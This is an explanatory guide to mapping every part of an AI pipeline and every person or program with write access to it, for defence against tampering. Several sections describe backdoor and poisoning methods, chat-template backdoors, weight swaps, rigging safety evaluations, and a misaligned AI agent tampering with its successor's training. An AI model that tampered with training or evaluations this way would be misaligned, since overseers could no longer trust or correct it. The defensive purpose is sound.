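# Who can modify an AI model: listing the people and automated systems with write access, and checking that unauthorised retraining is blocked

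## What it means to modify a model, and why it matters who can

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A modern language model has billions of them. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. A change to a model may therefore leave only slightly different numbers, without the edited lines that a colleague could inspect in ordinary software.

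Developers typically train a model in two stages. In the first and longer stage, pretraining, engineers gather data, largely from the public web. Training code feeds the data to the model in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text a little better. The code periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that declines some requests. Testers then run a set of evaluations on a checkpoint, and somebody approves it for release. A serving system loads the approved checkpoint and passes users' messages to it, usually preceded by a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.

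Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, and it usually costs far less than the original training. That low cost is a large part of the problem, because people can change a model without having to build one. Unauthorised retraining is any training or direct editing of a model that was not approved under the organisation's own rules. Rewriting the system prompt matters too, because it changes what every user reads without changing any weights.

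Companies control changes like these through accounts. An identity is an account under which a person or program acts. A permission lets an identity take one kind of action on one resource, such as overwriting files in the checkpoint store. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to identities according to their job, so that each new data engineer gets the same set. Write access is the ability to change something, not just read or use it. An audit log records which identity did what to which system and when. If three people share one account, the log doesn't show which of them acted.

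A company can be wrong about what its machines allow people to do, and the mistake can lead to serious losses. In the summer of 2024, a Beijing company told its AI short-drama department three times to move its files to a new server cluster, adding that the department would then lose its rights to the old one. The staff acknowledged the message. A month later, an engineer logged in to the old cluster with his old account and password, which still worked, and used top-level administrator rights to delete a different department's files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later. By then, 89 terabytes were gone, including training material and models the company had developed itself, according to the Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条, in *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). A court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison.

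### Stealing a model and changing one

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay as their owners approved them) and availability (the service keeps running). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality but doesn't change how the owner's model behaves. Tampering with a model breaches its integrity, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They argue that integrity is the neglected aim of the three. Companies already work on availability because outages cost money, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for protecting models against tampering.

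A company that knows exactly who can read its model's weights still doesn't know who can change the model, so it needs separate lists of people for theft and for unauthorised modification. Someone who can download the weights may have no way of putting an altered file back into service, while someone who can add documents to a training set or edit a system prompt may never be able to open the weights. Limits on outgoing network traffic make theft much harder but do almost nothing to stop an employee from altering a file where it is stored.

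### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an instruction to its chatbot Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. As Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone at the company to confirm it. xAI let users read the system prompt. Several of them found the instruction and pointed it out on the social network X, and xAI removed it.

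Babuschkin explained the lapse by saying that the employee, who had come from OpenAI, hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that the system was working as it should, which seems about half right. The open prompt let outsiders catch the change, but only after it had gone live, and nothing had stopped one person from deploying it.

The second change came on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. By xAI's own account, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player had earned, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The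 bot's strange answers revealed this change, whereas the text of the prompt had revealed the one in February.

xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, and it conceded that whoever made this one had circumvented it. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where anyone could comment on each change. It promised further checks so that employees can't modify the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems don't catch. It named nobody and did not explain how the person got past the review. (Grok itself, when users asked, blamed a "rogue employee". A chatbot's reply about its own maker's personnel is not evidence.)

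Only the promise of further checks could prevent a third incident. Publishing the prompts and monitoring the answers are useful because they shorten the time between a bad change and its discovery, but the change still reaches users first. The May case also shows that a written procedure gives little protection if an employee can go around it. Software that refuses to apply an edit until a second person approves it, a rule known as two-party approval, would have blocked both changes.

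### The ByteDance training runs

Grok's prompt changed after the model was in service. A dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, concerns training, and the facts are harder to establish.

ByteDance says that in June and July 2024 an intern in its commercial products and technology department, unhappy with how his team allocated resources, wrote and altered code to attack the training runs of a team research project, and that it dismissed him in August. In October the story spread on Chinese social media, with claims that more than 8,000 chips were affected and losses exceeded ten million dollars. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called those claims seriously exaggerated. In a statement that Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes in English, the company said the interference had affected one research project but not its commercial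 products or large models.

The intern, Tian Keyu, repeatedly denied the alleged code tampering, blamed another intern and complained to the police about rumours. ByteDance insiders said this was why the company sued, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 in *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*. The company asked the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. Suing an intern for such a sum is unusual in China, as The Star noted in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

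ByteDance won, but was awarded a fraction of that. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed this from a report by Bloomberg, whose journalists had seen a copy of the ruling. In the same report, Tian says he shut down another intern's program to free computing capacity for other researchers. He admits that this was wrong and describes it as a sort of vigilante act.

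Stopping a colleague's program is much less serious than writing code to spoil training runs, and a finding of breach of contract could rest on either. The case therefore doesn't prove that anyone sabotaged a model. In both accounts, though, an intern could interfere with other people's training work without anyone else's agreement.

聯合新聞網 repeats a press account in which the altered code sat in a shared model and made training results swing up and down, while the engineers in charge could not find the cause. ByteDance hasn't confirmed this detail, which would matter a lot if true. It seems plausible, because training results vary for many innocent reasons, and a team that sees an erratic run will probably suspect a bug or bad data well before it suspects a colleague.

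### Sabotage, subversion and who might attempt them

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity by what the attacker wants. In sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. In subversion, the attacker makes the model behave in ways that serve the attacker, while the developer still believes the model is sound.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish several grades of subversion. A model might lean consistently towards one political view, which an evaluator can find by asking enough political questions. It might instead carry a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, perhaps an odd phrase or a sign that it is working on a government's code, and then does something harmful such as writing insecure software. The most serious grade is a secret loyalty, where the model works towards the attacker's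 goals across many situations without a trigger. They think that backdoors are already feasible and that secret loyalties will require more capable models.

The real cases fit this scheme only loosely. By ByteDance's account, the incident there was sabotage, but it targeted a training project through its code, and Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks on training infrastructure. The Grok changes resemble the political kind of subversion, but they went through the system prompt, while Banerjee and Aarne concentrate on poisoned training data. Poisoned data may well be the more dangerous route, but the insiders in these cases used cruder methods, and a list of who can change a model has to cover those as well.

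Of the four kinds of actor that Banerjee and Aarne say might tamper with a model, they rank states as the likeliest. States have large budgets, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and a record of sabotaging weapons programmes and industrial plants. Insiders come next. These are employees whom a foreign service has recruited, or who act from ideology or a grievance. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, because a chief executive or chief technology officer can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may have influence over the people who would review it. Junior researchers are also a risk, because they handle data, training code and weights every day and attract little attention. An access list that covers engineers but not executives therefore leaves out some of the people with the most power to change the model.

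The third kind of actor is a misaligned AI agent, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an agent might tamper with the training of its successor so that the successor shares its goals. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time probably couldn't do this, but that later ones might soon be able to. Of their judgements, this is the most likely to go out of date, so a company shouldn't base its controls on it. An agent with write access to training code can also do damage simply by making a mistake.

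Terrorist groups are last on the list. The authors think these groups are moderately likely to try, but are mostly limited to crude tampering with public data because they lack money and skill. The authors leave out ordinary criminals because they think ransomware and theft pay better.

These descriptions all leave out people like the xAI employee of February 2025, who by Babuschkin's account was trying to help. Well-meaning people with too much access are probably far more common than spies, and the same control stops both.

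### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Testing each model thoroughly before release is a fairly good defence against sabotage, because a model that someone has made worse scores worse on benchmarks. If someone adds random noise to the weights, for example, the model's prediction error jumps, and engineers who logged the error at earlier checkpoints will see it. Testing seems less dependable against backdoors, and the evidence on them has become more worrying, so developers may not be able to rely on it to avoid most of this work.

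*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment so far on tampering with pretraining data. It tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. If an attacker needs a fixed share, bigger models are safer, because even a tenth of a percent of their training data is an impractical amount of text to plant.

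The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's parameters are, in effect, its weights). They varied the amount of clean data, mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and repeated each combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was harmless and easy to measure. The model should produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by 50 after the trigger.

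The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on the standard amount of data. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

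Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Without the trigger the model still refused, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

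Gibberish is simple to teach, and a subtler behaviour might need more documents. The largest model tested, at thirteen billion parameters, was also well short of the largest models that exist. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size, which goes further than the experiments do. Still, the number of documents needed stayed flat across a twentyfold range of model sizes, and it's hard to see why that would change in the defender's favour just beyond the range tested.

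Testers have trouble finding a backdoor from the outside. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible sequences. A tester who tries a million at random has about one chance in ten billion of hitting the right one. Testers can do better than guess, and some check the model's weights for suspicious patterns, but Banerjee and Aarne describe such methods as significantly underdeveloped.

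Inspecting the training data isn't a reliable way to detect planted behaviour either. Banerjee and Aarne summarise two recent results. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues asked a language model to screen the data and told it exactly how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like, but it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. Betley and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a backdoor by generalising from training data that contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so a reviewer who read every line would find nothing to object to.

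A test also cannot detect changes made after it. It covers one checkpoint under one set of instructions, so no evaluation of Grok's weights before 14 May could have revealed an instruction that somebody added on 14 May. Banerjee and Aarne raise a similar worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and replaces the genuine weights with it. They suggest that developers sign checkpoints and verify at each stage that the file is the one they signed. This guards against a swap, provided that the attacker cannot also sign checkpoints.

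A company's access controls don't cover everyone who can change its model, because some of those people have no account there. According to Banerjee and Aarne, in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which gave users a way around the model's safety rules. No permission setting at DeepSeek would have kept him out of a public repository. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to reach it, but Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet it less strictly than text from the web. For web text, the permission that matters belongs to whoever decides which sources go into the training set, and that person may never work with the model's weights directly.

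## Listing the parts whose change alters the model

A company that wants to know who can change its model should first list the parts that could be changed, because computer systems attach permissions to particular folders, repositories and settings. An administrator can look up who may overwrite a given folder, but not who may change "the model". Companies will probably start with the people who work on the model instead, but such a list tends to leave out anyone whose job sounds unrelated, such as the engineer who spreads traffic across servers.

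During post-training, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or a grader (a program that scores them by fixed rules) rates each answer, and the training code adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. An adapter is a small file of extra weights, produced by fine-tuning, that the server loads on top of the main ones. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. A chat template turns a conversation into the single text the model takes as input. Safety classifiers are usually smaller models that screen users' messages and the answers to them, and routing determines which server or model handles a message. A model registry records the versions of a model and which are approved for release.

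The last column of the table describes an ordinary set-up, in which nobody has added special logging.

| Part | What a change does | Where it sits | Does the change leave a trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | | |
| Training data | Teaches different behaviour, including backdoors | Data store | A new file date; the old contents survive only if the store keeps earlier versions |
| Data filters | Lets bad documents in, or throws good ones out | Code repository, sometimes with a model file | Edited code shows in the version history; a replaced model file may not |
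| Training code and settings | Alters what the weights pick up from the data | Code repository; some settings arrive with each run | Code, yes; settings typed in for one run, only if the scheduler saves them |
| Reward models and graders | Makes training favour different answers | Checkpoint store and code repository | Graders, yes; a replaced reward model shows little |
| Checkpoints | Replaces what the model has learned so far | Checkpoint store | A new file date; crude damage also shows as a jump in prediction error |
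| **Evaluation** | | | |
| Test sets | Removes the questions a bad model would fail | Evaluation repository | Yes, if someone reads the history |
| Scoring code | Counts bad answers as good | Evaluation repository | Yes, if someone reads the history |
| Pass thresholds | Lets a lower score through | Evaluation repository, or a shared document | Often poor in a shared document |
| Link between the version tested and the version released | Gives one model another model's results | Model registry | Only if the registry identifies the exact file tested |
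| **Deployment** | | | |
| Registry entry | Marks a different version as approved | Model registry | Usually an entry in the registry's history |
| Served weights | Gives users a different model | Serving machines | None, until someone compares them with the approved file |
| Adapters | Shifts behaviour while the main weights stay the same | A separate file | A check of the main weights doesn't reveal it |
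| System prompt | Gives every conversation new instructions | Serving configuration | Yes, if it sits in a repository; perhaps not in an admin panel |
| Chat template | Can slip hidden instructions into a conversation | Beside the weights, or in the same file | A check of the weights alone doesn't reveal it |
| Quantisation | Shifts behaviour slightly, and can hide a swap | Conversion script and the resulting file | The new file never matches the original, so a mismatch means nothing |
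| Safety classifiers | Lets through what the company meant to block | Model files and cut-off settings | As for served weights and settings |
| Routing | Sends some users to a different model or server | Serving configuration | Yes, but only some users get odd answers |
| Product settings | Changes how long the model reasons or how much of the conversation it receives | Application code | Yes, in the version history |

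### Filters and reward signals

An attacker who can't change the training data may still be able to change the filter that cleans it. Banerjee and Aarne describe replacing a filter with a less accurate one, or interfering with its development so that it never works well. They consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and assume that 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, are enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker would have to insert 287 million poisoned tokens to get that many past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, but only about 29 million if the filter catches 99%.

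A person who makes the filter worse by less than one percentage point therefore cuts the attacker's work to a tenth, however many documents a backdoor needs. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest testing the filter by planting documents it should catch and seeing whether it still catches them.

Reward signals are just as easy to overlook. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

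Once a model is trained on users' votes, every user has a very small amount of write access to it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that attackers could exploit this by prompting a model to give bad answers and then upvoting them. One sycophantic update suggests that votes belong on the list with the rest of the training data, though it doesn't show that such a campaign would work.

Mistakes in this part of training can also last a long time. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of one model's written reasoning to the reward function, which was not supposed to score it. The same error affected two other models.

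### Swapping approved weights for others

In a weight swap, an attacker replaces the approved weights with a poisoned copy. The attacker can make this copy by fine-tuning the approved model rather than training one from scratch. The new file can have the same size and format as the original, so the serving program loads it without an error.

The swap can happen in the checkpoint store after the tests have finished. Locking that store doesn't prevent a swap in the registry, where someone could edit an entry so that the approved name points to another file, or on the serving machines, which usually keep their own copy of the weights.

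Swaps should be easier to catch than poisoned data, because the company has an approved file to compare against. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking that served models match a reference hash, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. That doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step. A developer could instead save the weights, the batch of data and the random seeds at every step so that an auditor could follow each change, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to take too much storage to be practical.

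Quantisation also changes most of the numbers in the file by rounding them, so a legitimate compressed copy fails the hash comparison just as a poisoned one would. The company has to run its tests on the compressed copy and take the reference hash from it.

The organisation also needs to know which model file should be running where. RAND recommends a centralised inventory of production models, with governance and access control (MW.ISM-2). This control is easy to miss because it appears in the full list in an appendix, while the shorter table of weight protections in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* covers encryption, storage and restricted access but not an inventory.

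A company can't reliably detect swaps without such an inventory, but the inventory needs to cover more than models. A list of models would have a single entry for Grok, and that entry would have stayed correct while somebody rewrote the system prompt.

### Letting a bad model pass

Changing an evaluation doesn't change any model's answers. It changes which model users get.

Someone can get a model past a safety test without changing its weights. Suppose a company releases a model only if it refuses at least 98% of 1,000 harmful test requests, and a new model refuses only 940. Someone who wants it released could delete 45 of the 60 requests it answered, so that it refuses 940 out of 955, or 98.4%, and passes. They could also edit the scoring code to count an answer with a warning attached as a refusal, lower the threshold to 94%, or attach an earlier, safer model's results to the new model's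 registry entry. In each case, a hash comparison would correctly confirm that the company is serving the file it approved.

Tampering of this kind is hard to spot because the results look the same whether a test was deleted or never written. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April. Nobody had tampered with anything, but if someone had deleted a sycophancy test beforehand, the people approving the launch might have seen the same reports.

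Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the trial seemed to like it. So a pass threshold can be a person's judgement rather than a number in a file, and whoever can overrule a doubtful result has as much influence over the release as someone who can edit the number. The entry for thresholds should also include the rule for overruling them.

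### Changing the answers without changing the weights

The Grok incidents involved a system prompt, but other serving settings can also alter a model's answers. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. The API, which outside developers use to access the models directly, was unaffected.

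On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's text, and coding quality fell.

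Anthropic meant to make all three changes, although it didn't intend the bug, so these are not cases of unauthorised modification. Still, anyone with write access to the same code and settings could have done similar damage on purpose, and Anthropic's checks might not have stopped them. Human and automated code review both missed the bug. Several weeks of internal testing showed no visible problem with the prompt line. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Some staff were also using a different build of the product from the public one. Test results hold only for the settings used in the test, so a company's registry should record the prompt, template and settings alongside the weights.

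Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error in August 2025 that sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer conversations, and those users got worse answers. At first the error affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers who presumably didn't think of themselves as modifying a model made a routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic. The change made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

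Chat templates deserve more scrutiny than they get. A template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but it is often a small program that can contain conditions. Someone can add a rule that inserts an instruction before the company's system prompt whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this with fewer than ten added lines and tested it on eighteen models. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase appeared, and they measured no loss when it was absent.

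The files also passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for distributing open models. This matters most to a company that downloads a model instead of training one. According to Fogel and colleagues, the original developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers make many of the compressed files that people run. Whoever made the compressed file could have edited its template. A company can avoid that danger by writing its own templates, but employees who can edit them are still a risk.

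### Where to stop

A list of weights alone would leave out Grok's prompt and nearly everything that went wrong at Anthropic. Published guidance mostly errs by including too much. Google recommends an inventory of all the data, code, models and transformation tools that go into AI applications. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) is at least as broad, covering data, infrastructure, models and applications.

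That breadth makes sense for guidance that also deals with software flaws and leaks of personal data, but it covers most of the company when the question is only who can modify a model. Each entry will later need a list of people, an approval rule and somebody to read the logs, and a company with thousands of entries will probably maintain none of them well.

To decide whether a part belongs on the list, the company can imagine that someone changes only that part while everyone else carries on with their normal work. The part belongs on the list if users could end up with a model that behaves differently, or if a model that ought to fail could gain approval. If the change takes effect only after somebody accepts it, the company should list the place where they accept it.

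System prompts, filters and scoring code clearly belong on the list. A researcher's draft of new training code doesn't, because it has no effect until someone merges it into the shared repository, which is already listed. An outside supplier's compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, is harder to classify. One of Anthropic's problems in 2025 came from a hidden compiler fault that sometimes produced wrong results when the software picked the most likely next words. But a new compiler version reaches users only when the company installs it, so the list should include the setting that selects the version, not the compiler itself.

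A company can't control who edits the public web pages it uses as training data. It should list its training data store and the file that names the store's sources, and note that outsiders can write to the store indirectly by editing those pages.

The system that manages staff accounts fails the test because adding someone to a group doesn't change any of the model's answers until that person uses the new access. The account system belongs in the step of working out who can reach each part, where it matters a great deal.

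### An invented developer with seven write points

A hypothetical developer with 300 staff trains its own language model and offers it to the public as a chat assistant. It checks the parts in the table and finds that they are in seven places. Each place is called a write point because a change there alters the model's behaviour or its approval.

| Write point (invented developer) | What someone can change there |
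|---|---|
| Training data store | Documents, example conversations, people's ratings and users' votes, the list of sources |
| Training code repository | Training code, default settings, data filters, graders |
| Job scheduler | Which code, data, settings and starting checkpoint a training run uses |
| Checkpoint store | Checkpoints, reward models, adapters, compressed copies, classifier weights |
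| Model registry | Which file counts as approved, and which test results belong to it |
| Evaluation repository | Test sets, scoring code, pass thresholds |
| Serving configuration | System prompt, chat template, classifier cut-offs, routing, product settings, software versions, and the copies of the weights on the serving machines |

The job scheduler, which assigns training runs to chips, is the part the developer could most easily forget to list, because it holds neither data nor weights. But a person who can edit a run can switch it to a different dataset or start it from a different checkpoint, and so retrain the model without changing any code in the repository. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes a measure to prevent this, which allows only authorised users to start or modify training.

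To check that seven is the right number, the developer can trace one answer that a user received yesterday. An engineer lists every file and setting that the server read to produce the answer, then what produced each of those files, and so on back to the training data. A second engineer does the same for the approval, starting from the registry entry. Anything they find outside the seven places either fails the test for inclusion or becomes an eighth write point. The developer can also check whether the list includes the part at fault in each past incident, which at Anthropic would have identified the load balancer.

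## Listing the people who can make a change

Each of the seven write points has a settings page showing which accounts may change it. Every name on that page may be correct, but the list will probably be far too short. It can leave out people who get access through a group, people who run the underlying machines, and people who write code that runs under an account with write access. At the invented developer, the official list for the checkpoint store has 12 names, but a full search finds 75 people.

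### Access as a graph

An identity's effective permissions are everything it can do, whether directly or through its groups, its inherited rights or its ability to act as other identities. The clearest way to work them out is to draw a graph whose points are people, groups, programs and resources, with an arrow from A to B if A can change B or use B's permissions. A person has effective write access to the checkpoint store if a chain of arrows of any length leads from that person to the store.

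Here is a small example with five invented employees:

```
Ana    -- can write to -->       checkpoint store
Ben    -- belongs to -->         research group --> checkpoint store
Carla  -- can add people to -->  research group --> checkpoint store
Dev    -- can merge into -->     training code --> training job --> checkpoint store
Elif   -- can only read -->      checkpoint store
```

The store's settings page lists Ana, the research group, the training job and Elif. It names only one person who can change the checkpoints, but four people can. Carla isn't in the research group, but she can add herself to it. Dev has no permission on the store, but he can merge code into the training repository, and the training job runs that code with its own permission to write checkpoints.

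An engineer can find all four people by starting at the store and working backwards. The starting set is everything with direct write permission, which is Ana, the research group and the training job. Each round then adds everything with an arrow to something already in the set. The first round adds Ben, Carla and the training code, and the second adds Dev. The search ends when a round adds nothing new. Elif is never added, because reading a checkpoint doesn't change it.

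A company-wide policy can stop an engineer from overwriting a folder even if her own policy allows it. The guide *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes effective permissions as the intersection of all the policies that apply. An arrow therefore belongs in the graph only if no relevant policy blocks the access it represents.

Approvals remove arrows too. If the repository refuses Dev's code until a colleague accepts it, he can no longer reach the store alone. He could still reach it with a willing colleague, but the graph only shows people who can act alone, so a company worried about collusion would have to check pairs as well. Anyone who can bypass the approval keeps their arrow. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) warns that people may get around a two-person rule by forcing a submission through, or by opening the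 files directly instead of using the standard tools.

### From the settings page to a list of names

A company can get the same answer without drawing anything, by taking these steps in order:

1. Export the permissions at each write point. Keep every identity that can write, delete or edit the permissions themselves.
2. Replace each group with its members. Groups can contain other groups, so repeat this until only individual accounts remain.
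3. Add inherited and administrator rights. Someone who can write to an entire cloud account can usually write to every folder in it, and the folder's own page may not mention them.
4. Add the people who could grant themselves access, such as anyone who can edit a policy, add members to a group or reset a colleague's password.
5. Add the people whose code the training job runs, if they can get code into it without anyone else's agreement.
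6. Remove duplicates, so that each person appears once.
7. Check the names against staff records, to find people who have left or changed jobs.

The sixth step is harder than it sounds because it involves matching accounts to people. The same engineer may appear as an email address in the cloud system, a nickname on the site that hosts the code and a number in the payroll. Accounts that nobody can match to a person deserve attention first. Some of these will belong to programs, which need their own inventory.

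People who have left stay on the list for as long as their accounts work, because it covers everyone who can make a change, whether or not they should be able to. People who have changed jobs within the company are harder to spot, since staff records still show them as current employees. The Beijing engineer who deleted 89 terabytes still worked for the company, but his account had kept rights that his department had lost. To find such cases, someone has to compare each person's access with their current job, and keep doing so because the list starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished.

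### Seventy-five people instead of twelve

The invented developer follows the steps for its checkpoint store. The developer's cluster, the set of machines that runs training jobs, has its own administrators. The cloud administrators also manage staff accounts, groups and laptops, so the fourth step adds nobody to the list.

| Route to the checkpoint store (invented developer) | Entries |
|---|---|
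| Named on the store itself | 12 |
| Members of groups with access | 26 |
| Cloud administrators | 6 |
| Cluster administrators | 5 |
| Can merge training code without a second reviewer | 40 |
| **Total entries** | **89** |
| Duplicates | −14 |
| **People** | **75** |

That is equal to a quarter of the company's 300 staff. Every entry on the official list was correct, and the person who maintains it may have been careful. An auditor who expanded the groups and then stopped would have found at most 38 people, about half the true number.

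Most of the difference comes from the 40 people who can merge training code without review. Many of them probably don't know that they can alter a checkpoint, because they think of their work as writing code. Requiring a second person to review their code would shorten the list by up to 40 people, more than any other single change. The reduction would be smaller if some of them can also alter a checkpoint in another way.

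The count of 75 people covers only one of the seven write points. It may leave out the person who edits the system prompt and the person who sets the pass mark for a safety test. The company has to repeat the exercise for the other six write points and then merge the results.

### Four records and what each one misses

A company will have at least four records to draw on, and people in different departments usually look after them.

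| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Who works here, in which team, and who has left | What anyone can change; often contractors, and accounts that somebody created directly in another system |
| Cloud permissions | Which users and roles can write to a store | Which people can use a role; who controls the code that runs under it |
| Code-host settings | Who can merge code, and who can skip review | What the code can change once it runs |
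| Cluster roles | Who can start, edit or enter a training job | What the job can write to outside the cluster; who has a copy of a shared administrator login |

Dev's access to the checkpoint store depends on three of these systems. The code host shows that he can merge code, the cluster shows that the job runs his code, and the cloud permissions show that the job can write to the store. Someone who audits each system separately, however thoroughly, could miss that Dev can change the checkpoints.

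When the records conflict, the company should rely on the system that enforces the permission. If the directory shows that someone left in March but the cloud still accepts their login, they can still change the model.

Code-host settings need careful reading, because the people who can see code may be a very different group from the people who can change it. In late 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express reported that anybody at OpenAI with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had stored most of its code in a single shared repository, according to five people familiar with its practices. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the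 weights.

This evidence is about secrecy and doesn't establish who could merge a change. A more relevant detail in the story comes from three people who said that OpenAI's employees often modified internal tools for their work, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models, and that the company didn't always test those changes for security problems. They worried that outsiders could break in. But if a sandbox's results count towards a release, anyone who can modify the sandbox may be able to affect the approval, so they should be on the list. OpenAI says that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

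The story also gives a reason to keep the list short even if every employee is honest. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers, with help from an Anthropic model, broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Someone who takes over an employee's account can get that employee's permissions, so a list of 75 people gives an attacker 75 accounts to target. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

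### What software can work out

According to AWS, security teams used to trace internal access by reviewing policies by hand or with pattern-matching tools. Software can now trace some of this access automatically. In June 2025, AWS added a feature to its Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer that reports who inside an organisation can reach a chosen resource (AWS, 2025).

The customer selects the resources that matter most. Every day, IAM Access Analyzer evaluates the policies attached to users, roles and those resources, together with limits that apply to the whole organisation. It produces a finding wherever a user or role has what AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* calls a "possible access path" to a resource. It also works out the total permissions each user or role has, which should let a company separate those who can write from those who can only read.

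AWS explains its method most fully for access from outside an organisation. The software translates each policy into a logical statement and passes it to solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. This is better than testing a few sample requests, because a solver can consider every request the policy covers. The external analysis ignores logs of past activity, so it still lists people who have never used their access, as an inventory of who could make a change should.

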